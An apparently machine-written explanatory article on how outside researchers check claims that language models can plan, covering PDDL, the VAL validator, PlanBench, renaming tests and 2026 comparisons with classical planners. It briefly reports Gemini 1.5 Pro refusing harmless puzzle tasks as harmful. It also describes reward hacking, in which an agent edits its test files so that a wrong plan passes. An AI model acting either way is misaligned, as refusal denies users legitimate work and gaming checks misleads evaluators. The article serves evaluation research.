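# Third-party verification of planning ability in language models

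## What a planning claim says and how a plan is checked

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Examples include getting parcels to the right cities with a few trucks and moving patients between hospital beds when some of the beds still need cleaning. Classical planners, which are search programs built for this purpose, have solved such problems for decades. Language models learn to continue text and were not designed as planners, but their developers claim that each new one plans better than the last. Third-party verification means checking such a claim from outside the company that makes it.

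### What the claim leaves open

Nobody can check the claim "this model plans better" without knowing which system did the planning, on which tasks, with what budget, and compared with what. A different answer to any of these can reverse the verdict.

A planning claim needs to specify the harness as well as the model. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that surround the model when people use it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, performed on the same 40 solvable tasks in several set-ups. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of them (95% interval 65 to 90%) when it reasoned in writing and then submitted a whole plan. It solved 40% (25 to 55%) when it worked as an agent, choosing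 one action at a time through tools, with a single illegal action ending the attempt.

Tasks with the same name can differ enormously in size. In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, the task is to rearrange stacked blocks, and a score means little unless the number of blocks is given. Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a widely used test set, have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) used tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

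A budget covers money, time, tokens and attempts, though attempts are easy to overlook. If a model finds a valid plan in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts would include at least one valid plan about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), and a checking program could pick it out with very little computation. Using more tokens does not always help, though. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes and grades several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate of three out of four models.

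How a language model compares with classical planning depends on which planner is used for the comparison. Corrêa and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of their 360 tasks. That is about level with the 204 solved by LAMA, the classical planner that earlier studies of language models had used for comparison, but well short of the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

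The same paper gives an example of a checkable claim. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools and with one attempt per task, produced valid plans for 245 of 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, compared with 234 for the planner Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Even so, it is not obvious what an equal computing budget would be, because the planners ran on a single processor core and the language models ran on clusters of graphics processors.

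### Tasks, plans and the language for writing them

The word "valid" has an exact meaning in these results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define a planning task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the start state and G the set of goal states. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. It is a partial function, and action a is not allowed in state s if γ(s, a) has no value.

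A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action is allowed in the state where it is taken, meaning that each state sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) exists. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, s_T, belongs to G. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. If all actions have the same cost, an optimal plan is a shortest valid plan. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan, even if it is not optimal.

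Some tasks have no valid plan. For example, a goal that puts block A on block B and block B on block A is unsolvable, and the right answer is to say so. Confirming that answer requires a proof that no plan exists, because however many plans fail when run, another might still work.

Writing out every state of a task by hand is impractical, so researchers use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced in 1998. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of objects, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions. The task file describes one instance, with its own objects, start and goal. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it), add effects (facts it makes true) and delete effects (facts it makes false). Applying action a in state s produces the state γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a))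 ∪ add(a) if pre(a) ⊆ s, and otherwise the action is not allowed.

### One task, a good plan and a bad one

In Blocksworld, a single arm moves the blocks and holds at most one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The arm can lift only a clear block, one with nothing on top, and can stack a block only on a clear one.

Let block A start on block B, with B and C on the table. The goal is to have B on C. This four-step plan is valid:

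| Step | Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; arm empty |
| 1 | unstack A from B | A on B; A clear; arm empty | arm holds A; B and C on the table; B and C clear |
| 2 | put down A | arm holds A | A, B and C on the table, all clear; arm empty |
| 3 | pick up B | B on the table; B clear; arm empty | arm holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
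| 4 | stack B on C | arm holds B; C clear | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; arm empty |

It is also optimal. The arm cannot lift B until A is out of the way, and the only other place for A, on top of C, would block the goal.

A shorter plan, to pick up B and then stack B on C, is invalid even though it reads well and has the right last step. A is still on B, so B is not clear, and the first action is not allowed.

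VAL is the usual program for telling such plans apart. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL reads the domain file, the task file and the plan, and rejects a plan that does not fit the declared types. It then goes through the plan once, starting from s₀. At each step it tests the preconditions, removes the delete effects and adds the add effects. After the last step it tests the goal.

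For the four-step plan, a detailed VAL report lists the facts that each step deletes and adds. Step 1 deletes the facts that A is on B, that A is clear and that the arm is empty, and adds the facts that the arm holds A and that B is clear. After step 4, the report shows that the plan ran to the end and is valid.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that the two-step plan fails. The program's documentation, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists a verbose option that also gives the reason. With this option, VAL identifies the failed action, "pick up B" at step 1, and advises making "B is clear" true. The advice does not include actions that would achieve this, and Howey and colleagues remark that finding them can, in the worst case, amount to planning all over again.

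*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) distinguishes an unmet precondition from an unmet goal, which VAL would report if the good plan stopped after step 3, and from an illegal parameter, such as a block that does not exist. Researchers also translate these reports into plain English and return them to a model for another try. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces one such message, which reports the same fault as in the example above, an attempt at step 7 to pick up a red block that was not clear. A model that gets such messages is part of a different system from one that gets a single try, and its score measures something different.

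A verdict from VAL is about as firm as evidence on language models gets, but it also depends on other software. An extractor must first turn the model's prose into a list of actions. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) marks a response as wrong if its extractor cannot reasonably get a plan out of it, so some formatting slips count as planning failures. VAL itself may also contain errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that its code includes many speed optimisations, which obscure how the program relates to the official meaning of PDDL and might make the two diverge. This is unlikely to be a problem for plain Blocksworld, but it matters more for the extensions of PDDL that deal with time and continuous change.

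### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a plan takes one pass through it, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The checker never has to choose between actions. Finding a plan means searching among states, and the number of states grows rapidly with the number of objects. A block-stacking problem with one arm has 22 possible states with three blocks and about 105 million with ten.

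Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) recounts. STRIPS is the basic core of PDDL, and every fact in it is either true or false. PSPACE-completeness gives both an upper and a lower bound on the problem's difficulty.

For the upper bound, a computer with unlimited time can settle the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. The proof repeatedly halves the plan. A plan of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from state s to state t exactly when there is a midpoint m that is at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps from s and from which t is at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps away. The computer tries one midpoint after another and reuses the same memory for both halves. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so n rounds of halving suffice.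 The computer needs to store only about one state per round.

For the lower bound, Bylander showed that STRIPS actions can simulate the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial memory can therefore be translated into a planning task, so a fast method for all planning tasks would also solve all of those problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and few theorists expect to. The result holds even if each action changes only one fact.

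This is a statement about the worst case over all possible domains. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planners still do well in a wide range of domains, and that Bylander attributed this to methods that exploit the structure of the particular domain. Blocksworld has such a structure, since putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro do this in its written reasoning. A model that solves a large Blocksworld task has tracked a long list of changes without error, which is an achievement, but it need not have done any search.

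Checking a plan takes little computation relative to the plan's length, but it takes little relative to the size of the task only when the plan is reasonably short. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time and never a larger disc onto a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 20 discs that is 1,048,575 moves, although the task file needs only a few hundred facts. A checker has to go through every move, and a model with a cap on its output may be unable to write the whole plan.

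Within that limit, the asymmetry lets an outside researcher with a laptop check plans from a model that took a data centre to train, without having to trust the model, its explanations or its developer.

### Who counts as a third party

A third-party evaluator neither built the model nor reports to its developer. Corrêa and colleagues qualify because they work at universities in Britain, Brazil and Sweden and accessed the models through the companies' APIs. A contractor who needs the developer's approval before publishing is not a third party, even if the work is good.

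A third-party evaluator can rerun the developer's test or design a new one. Rerunning it with the same tasks, harness and scoring shows whether the published number is reproducible, but any flaws in the test remain. A new test shows whether the ability extends beyond the tasks the developer chose. A lower score on the new test does not prove the developer's number false, since the new tasks may be harder or the new harness worse. The evaluator's options also depend on access, which can range from a public interface to the model's internals.

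A score can mislead even when every plan it counts is valid. If a model's training data contains the test tasks or close copies of them, which is called contamination, the model may reproduce a plan it could not have found on its own, and that plan will still pass VAL.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the intended task. For example, an agent that can write to its test files could replace the goal with one that the start state nearly meets. VAL would then correctly validate a plan for the wrong task.

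Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Valmeekam and colleagues doubted the construct validity of planning tests built on common-sense tasks, because it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving what it has read about how people do such tasks.

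## Tests scored by a plan validator

Formal planning tasks remove part of that difficulty. The domain file states every rule and can use any names, and VAL checks whether a plan follows the rules. A group at Arizona State University did much of the early work with language models on such tasks. Authors still cite the group's results from 2023 and 2024, although those results no longer describe the best models.

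### The first results

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave Blocksworld tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, and to BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Each prompt explained the rules in English, showed one task with its solution and then set a new task. GPT-3 produced a valid plan for 6 of 600 tasks (1%), InstructGPT-3 for 41 of 600 (6.8%) and BLOOM for 4 of 250 (1.6%). The study's headline figure of about 3% is the average of these rates.

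The tasks were small, with no more than five blocks each, and most had a solution of eight steps or fewer. Neither OpenAI model solved any task with five blocks. Fast Downward, a classical planner, found optimal plans for the same tasks in 0.149 seconds on average.

The researchers also gave 50 people one task each, and 39 of them (78%) wrote a valid plan. Of those 39 plans, 35 were optimal, although the researchers hadn't asked for the shortest plan. The people had some advantages, but these were far too small to explain the gap between 78% and 7%. They practised on an example first and earned a bonus for a valid plan, and the researchers read their plans by hand to check for mistakes in translating them into formal actions.

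The researchers then replaced the worked example in the prompt for each task that InstructGPT-3 had solved. Accuracy dropped drastically, which they took as a sign that the model was mostly matching patterns in the example.

Valmeekam and colleagues' PlanBench extended the test to about 26,250 prompts, eight kinds of question and a second domain, Logistics, in which trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, produced valid plans for 206 of the 600 Blocksworld tasks (34.3%). It also did badly on some simpler questions. Given a state and a list of actions, it named the resulting state correctly in only 191 of 600 cases (31.8%), and a model that loses track of the state will write invalid plans even if its strategy is sensible. In another test, the new task was the worked example with its goal facts in a different order, and GPT-4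 failed 139 of 600 times even though it could have copied the plan.

### Renaming the blocks

PlanBench also contains versions of the same tasks with the names changed. This renaming, called obfuscation, is the standard way to test how much a model relies on familiar words.

In the worked example with blocks A, B and C, the action "unstack A from B" might become "jx4 p9 k2", and the fact "A is clear" might become "w7 p9". The renaming σ gives each name exactly one new name and never uses a new name twice. The renamed transition function γ_σ then satisfies γ_σ(σ(s), σ(a)) = σ(γ(s, a)), which means that renaming a state and an action and then acting gives the same result as acting first and renaming afterwards. Applying this to every step shows that a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is. The number of states and the length of the shortest plan stay the same, and a classical planner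 does equally well on both versions. A language model's score should drop little if it plans from the rules in the prompt, but a lot if it relies on what it has read about stacking blocks.

PlanBench's obfuscated sets replace the original names with either misleading ordinary words or random strings. Mystery Blocksworld, the best known of these sets, uses ordinary words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested about ten models on it. Llama 3.1 405B did best on plain Blocksworld, solving 376 of 600 tasks, but it solved only 5 of 600 in the Mystery version. GPT-4 had the highest Mystery score, with 26 of 600.

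A further test included the translation in the prompt, in case the models could plan but had failed to see that the strange words described blocks. GPT-4 still reached only 10%, although language models are generally good at translating between notations.

Misleading words can lead a model to refuse a task, a problem that random strings may avoid. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the Mystery tasks on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, so the researchers had no score to report for it.

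### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers, and presented it as a new kind of model. The Arizona group had its first results within about a week. A second paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added Logistics and Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them.

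| Task set | Tasks | Valid plans from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics with random names | 200 | 52% |
| Sokoban, 1 to 4 boxes | 55 | 12.7% |

The results in the first two rows were a real advance on those of every earlier model. Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022 and might have been in o1's training data, so the researchers made up new random names for the third row. They also changed the prompt from English to PDDL, so the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% could come from the names, the notation or earlier exposure. Another prompt change, adding a worked example to the Mystery tasks, lowered o1-preview's total from 317 to 247.

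The larger Blocksworld tasks needed at least 20 steps, and most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. The tasks used the ordinary Blocksworld names, so vocabulary cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a Blocksworld or Logistics plan exists, while the same problem is PSPACE-complete for Sokoban. The scores of 94% and 12.7% fit that difference, although grids of at most 10 by 10 squares provide little evidence about the worst case.

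OpenAI staff had also suggested that o1 could recognise impossible problems. To test this, the researchers added a fact to the goal of each of 100 small Blocksworld tasks, making the goal unreachable. The model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable. It returned a full plan for 54, which had to be wrong, and a dot or an "empty plan" marker for the remaining 19. The researchers counted those 19 as errors, because an empty plan is right only when the start already meets the goal. Counting them as correct would have raised the score to 46%. With random names, the model recognised 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. VAL is not used to score an answer of "impossible", so these figures depend on how the researchers built the tasks.

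Fast Downward solved every task in the 600-task sets and both Logistics sets. It took about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer in the first paper's runs, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview on plain Blocksworld and 111 seconds with random names. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 tasks, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. The second paper's experiments with o1 models cost more than $4,000 in total. The number of hidden reasoning tokens levelled off on harder tasks, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped them. If so, a later version without the cap might have scored higher.

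The same group paired o1-preview with a verifier that returned errors to the model so it could try again. On the larger Blocksworld tasks, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. It would be false for a developer to quote the 98.2% for o1-preview alone. On Sokoban, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6%.

### The 2026 comparison with classical planners

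Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger tasks, and the May 2026 version of their paper reverses the earlier conclusion. Their eight domains come from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld and Sokoban, the domains are Childsnack (making sandwiches and serving them to children, some with allergies), Floortile (robots painting floor tiles in a pattern), Miconic (a lift carrying passengers), Rovers (planetary rovers collecting samples and sending data), Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate) and Transport (delivering packages by vehicle).

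The researchers generated 45 new tasks per domain, with sizes in the same ranges as the competition's test set. The Childsnack tasks have between 4 and 284 children, and the Sokoban tasks have between 1 and 78 boxes. Each prompt contained the two PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. Models had no tools and got one attempt at each task, which the researchers repeated only after network faults or rate-limit errors. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners, LAMA, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar (another winner from the 2023 competition), each had 30 minutes per task.

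The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced all the names, which does not affect the planners.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
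| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

The results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 45 tasks across Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, and lost to it by 34 across the other four. Childsnack accounts for 21 of those 45, and without it the planner would lead by 211 to 201. The overall order therefore depends on which domains the organisers of the 2023 competition chose, aside from whether a lead of 11 tasks could be due to chance.

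Corrêa and colleagues observe that the language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Childsnack, for instance, a cook who understands the rules can follow much the same routine for each child. Rovers and Sokoban have less of this repetition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about a third of the tasks there. The best language model in this test arguably planned about as well as the best planner overall, though they were strong in different domains.

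Plan length was less of an obstacle than the o1 results suggest. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in Miconic. A model could not write a plan that long by luck, since a single illegal step makes it invalid.

Scores in the study rose quickly from older models to newer ones. On the same tasks with the same prompt, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, solved 157.

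These results show only whether a model finds any valid plan. Classical planners keep a clear advantage at finding plans that are guaranteed to be as short as possible. They also need far less computing power. The planners typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

Outsiders can check the study by building similar tasks, since the paper lists the size ranges, the prompt and the exact model versions. The researchers promise to publish the original tasks and logs, but only after a journal or conference accepts the paper. The newest model they tested was a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any claim about a later model needs a new run.

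### What renaming did to the newer models

Every model that had solved any tasks solved fewer in total after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 5.7% of its solved tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 12.9%, GPT-5 25.9% and DeepSeek-R1 40.8%, while GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of the tasks it had solved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 231 does not measure symbolic planning alone, because the model often worked out which domain lay behind the random names. Corrêa and colleagues found this in the model's written reasoning, which Google makes available. Sokoban, for example, is recognisable under any names because it has a grid on which something pushes something else. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Once it has recognised Blocksworld, it can use what it learned about Blocksworld in training, including the trick of putting all the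 blocks on the table first.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by seven both in the four domains it identified (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). If recognition had limited the drop, the total should have fallen further in the unidentified domains. The equal drops are decent evidence that recall of known domains does not explain the result. However, a model may draw on familiar material without naming it, and all eight domains were public before Google trained the model. Ruling this out would require testing on domains that no model has seen.

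Obfuscation can also make a task harder in ways that have little to do with planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It may have lost some of the 14 tasks because it reached that limit.

In a few domains, some models scored higher on the renamed tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30 to 34 in Transport, Gemini 3 Pro from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 to 41 in Spanner. Renaming cannot make a task structurally easier, but the extra reasoning may have helped, or scores may vary this much from run to run. The two explanations cannot be distinguished with one attempt per task, and a difference of four tasks in a single domain is weak evidence of a real effect.

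### Studies that still find failure

Other recent papers report that language models cannot plan beyond a few dozen steps, or that they fail on puzzles a child could solve. The models, output limits and kinds of task in these papers differ from those in the 2026 comparison, so it is not obvious whether the results contradict each other.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimal version of Sokoban, in which the player stands at one end of a corridor, the goal is at the other end, and one box is in between. The player solves it by walking in the same direction throughout. The 80 maps had corridors 5 to 100 squares long, each in four orientations, and the models attempted each map eight times. The methods section lists DeepSeek-R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.

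Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The researchers explain this by assuming that a model has a small chance p of miscounting at each step, so it gets through a corridor of length ℓ with probability (1 − p)^ℓ. For p = 0.02, that is about 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100 squares. The curve fits the general shape of the results, but not the unexpected peak in GPT-5-mini's accuracy at 50 squares, which the researchers suspect comes from memorisation.

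In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote a PDDL task file for each corridor and handed it to a classical planner, which did all the planning. Accuracy improved only modestly. Syntax errors in the file occurred in just seven of 320 runs. In many of the failures, the file described a shorter corridor than the real one, and the planner correctly solved the wrong task. These mistakes must come from reading the map, which is a long row of identical characters, because the planner cannot have made them. This suggests that the decline has a cause other than a failure to plan ahead, although the January 2026 text of the paper described it as a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The published version of Monti and colleagues is more cautious and attributes the decline to accumulating errors and the difficulty of counting characters.

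GPT-5's 1,729-step plan supports that explanation. The tasks in the comparison with classical planners were written in PDDL, which names every object, so a model never has to count hash signs. Someone could settle the matter by running the same model on the same corridors twice, once as a character map and once in PDDL.

Monti and colleagues also cite failures on the 8-puzzle, where counting is a less likely explanation. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid with one gap until they are in order. Researchers tested four language models on the puzzle without tools, using several prompt styles. Corrective feedback helped some combinations of model and prompt, although many of the successful runs were long and indirect. In a final condition, a program gave the models only legal moves to choose from, but none of them solved any puzzles.

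The models were shown which moves were legal but chose poorly among them. They went round in loops or picked moves that brought the tiles no closer to the goal. Moves of the second kind aren't always mistakes, because even the best solution to a sliding puzzle sometimes has to move a tile away from its place. Still, zero is a poor score on a puzzle that a simple search program solves at once. The 8-puzzle has no equivalent of putting all the blocks on the table, so it tests search more directly than Blocksworld does. The result doesn't establish how well the models write whole plans, because choosing one move at a time is a different task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate roughly halved when it worked that way.

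*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) measured the effect of renaming in smaller steps. It replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% as more names were replaced. The model never declined to answer, so the whole loss came from malformed or illegal actions. With only 40 tasks, the 95% intervals for 0% and 100% replacement (52 to 80% and 26 to 55%) overlap slightly, and the difference between the last two success rates is not meaningful.

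This paper does not contradict the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fall from 27 solved tasks to 16 is a loss of about 41%, almost exactly the share that DeepSeek-R1 lost when Corrêa and colleagues renamed everything. The researchers allowed at most 2,048 output tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. They make no claim about the large commercial models, which they could not afford to test. Their tasks were also very small. In the pool that supplied the 40 tasks, half had a shortest plan of four steps or fewer, and some had a goal that was already true at the start.

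The absolute scores in this paper also need careful reading. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model solves 30.0% of 40 Blocksworld tasks, compared with the 67.5% above. A different sample of tasks might explain the gap. The introduction also cites PlanBench as showing that the best models solve fewer than 3% of standard tasks, but PlanBench's own table gives GPT-4 34.3%. When a current paper cites the 3% figure, it is worth checking against the original, where it is an average over three models from before 2023.

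Outside testers can estimate the difficulty of a task without solving it. Debnath and colleagues used an old method from classical planning that treats actions as if they never make any fact false. This makes it easy to calculate how soon each goal fact could become true, and the estimate is the sum of these values over all the unmet goal facts. Across three domains, the estimate's rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan averaged 0.93, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects. A tester could use it to report scores by difficulty, or to check that two sets of tasks are about equally hard. The researchers tried it only on tasks that a simple search could solve within 12 steps, so it may not work as well for plans of several hundred steps.

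Of the possible explanations for the differences in scores, the choice of model is the strongest. With the same tasks and prompt, changing the model moved the score from 0 to 245 out of 360. The kind of task comes next, since counting characters and picking moves one at a time both cause trouble that writing plans from PDDL does not. There is little evidence about output limits, because none of these studies varied only the limit. In the corridor test, many answers reached the cap of 32,768 tokens, but Monti and colleagues found that the reasoning mostly repeated a single step, so a higher cap would probably not have helped.

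### Errors between the answer and the validator

Each of these studies had its own way of turning a model's written answer into formal actions for checking.

In the o1 tests, o1-preview did not always keep to the required format, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini translate its answers into PDDL, and a small program then removed stray symbols before the check. GPT-4o-mini could have damaged a good plan by dropping a step, or fixed a bad one by correcting the name of a block. It probably did little of the planning, since on its own it solved 53 of the 600 Blocksworld tasks and none of the Mystery tasks, compared with the 587 and 317 valid plans reported for o1-preview. Small repairs are harder to rule out, because correcting a name takes no planning ability. The reported score therefore reflects both models, and nobody can tell how far it is from o1-preview's own score without the original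 answers.

The 2023 study had a rule to leave out answers that the extractor could not read, while PlanBench counts them as wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 tasks, 40 of its plans are valid, and the extractor cannot read another 20 answers. The model scores 40% under PlanBench's rule, but 40 out of 80, or 50%, if the unreadable answers are left out. The change of rule seems to have made no difference for InstructGPT-3, which has 41 out of 600 in both papers, but it could matter a great deal for a model that writes long, chatty answers.

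The 2026 comparison prompts models to write the plan between two tags and in the same format as the solved examples, which leaves less for an extractor to interpret. A model that doesn't follow the format may still lose points, which is fair if the claim is about following instructions but not if it is about planning.

Some tests appear to validate plans but check something narrower. Monti and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the optimal plan character by character. In a corridor with one sensible route, this is nearly the same as checking validity, but in ordinary Sokoban it would reject many valid plans. The researchers say they will use a solver-based check for such maps. Debnath and colleagues wrote their own program to run the plans. Such a checker is easy to test against VAL, as long as the test includes both valid and invalid plans.

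An outside tester can measure the conversion error by having a person translate a sample of the original answers into formal actions, without improving them, and comparing VAL's results for these translations with its results for the test's own conversions. If the results differ for 5 out of 100 answers, a two-point gap between two models may be due to formatting.

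## Unseen domains and private test sets

Blocksworld remains the same puzzle when its blocks are renamed. To test whether a model can plan in unfamiliar situations, a tester must keep something out of its training. Researchers call this a held-out test, but these tests vary greatly in strength.

### What each kind of held-out test rules out

| What the tester holds back | Explanation of a high score that it rules out | Explanation that remains |
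|---|---|---|
| New instances of a known domain | The model recalls a plan for this exact task | It has learned a routine for this domain |
| Larger instances | Its routine works only at the sizes it trained on | Its routine works at any size |
| A new domain | It has learned a routine for this domain | The domain closely resembles one it knows |
| A set that only the evaluator has seen | The developer trained it on these tasks | The developer trained it on tasks very like them |

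Without larger instances, for example, the Arizona group would have missed o1-preview's sharp drop in Blocksworld, however many new small tasks it tried.

Secrecy and novelty are separate properties. A secret set of Blocksworld tasks still tests a familiar domain, and a new domain is no longer new to later models once the tester publishes it. The strongest test uses a new domain that only the evaluator has seen.

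It is hard to say how new a domain is. Logistics and Transport have different names and files, but both are about vehicles carrying packages. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes puzzle tests for AI, describes a check for similarity in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on a set of small computer games. Its developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined together. The same check would work for planning domains, though it finds overlap only with the domains the tester thinks to compare.

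### A small model trained on ten domains

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters, on both new instances and new domains. They generated 4,000 tasks for each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport. A classical planner called Probe solved the tasks, and VAL checked its plans. The researchers trained the model on 80% of these 40,000 examples and used the rest to monitor the training.

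After three passes through the training examples, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new tasks from the same ten domains, but for none of the 500 tasks from Rover and Briefcase, two domains it had not trained on.

The 82.9% is an average of very uneven results. The model solved every test task in Floortile and Spanner, but only 56% in Parking and 16% in Satellite. Its score of zero in the two new domains is statistically reliable. If its true success rate in one of them were 2%, it would fail all 250 tasks less than 1% of the time. However, two domains provide only limited evidence about new domains in general.

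The model's failed plans mostly obeyed the rules. They used correct PDDL, gave actions objects of the right type and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could therefore apply rules it was reading for the first time, but could not use them to reach the goal. A count of valid plans doesn't show why the others failed, so VAL's detailed reports are worth keeping.

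The researchers also trained three variants of the model to find out what it relied on.

| Version | Average, ten known domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Renamed symbols | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compact plan format | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| VAL as reward | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

For the renamed version, Belcamino and colleagues replaced names in both the training and test tasks, and gave every task its own set of names. This removes the meaning of the words and stops the model from learning that a given symbol always stands for the same action. They point out that their set-up cannot separate these two effects. The share of renamed examples also rose gradually from zero to 100% during training, so the model practised on about half as many renamed tasks as the standard model did on ordinary ones, which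 may account for some of the drop.

The compact format left out the step numbers, the brackets and the word END, and a program restored them before VAL checked the plan. The plans were the same, yet the average fell by more than ten points.

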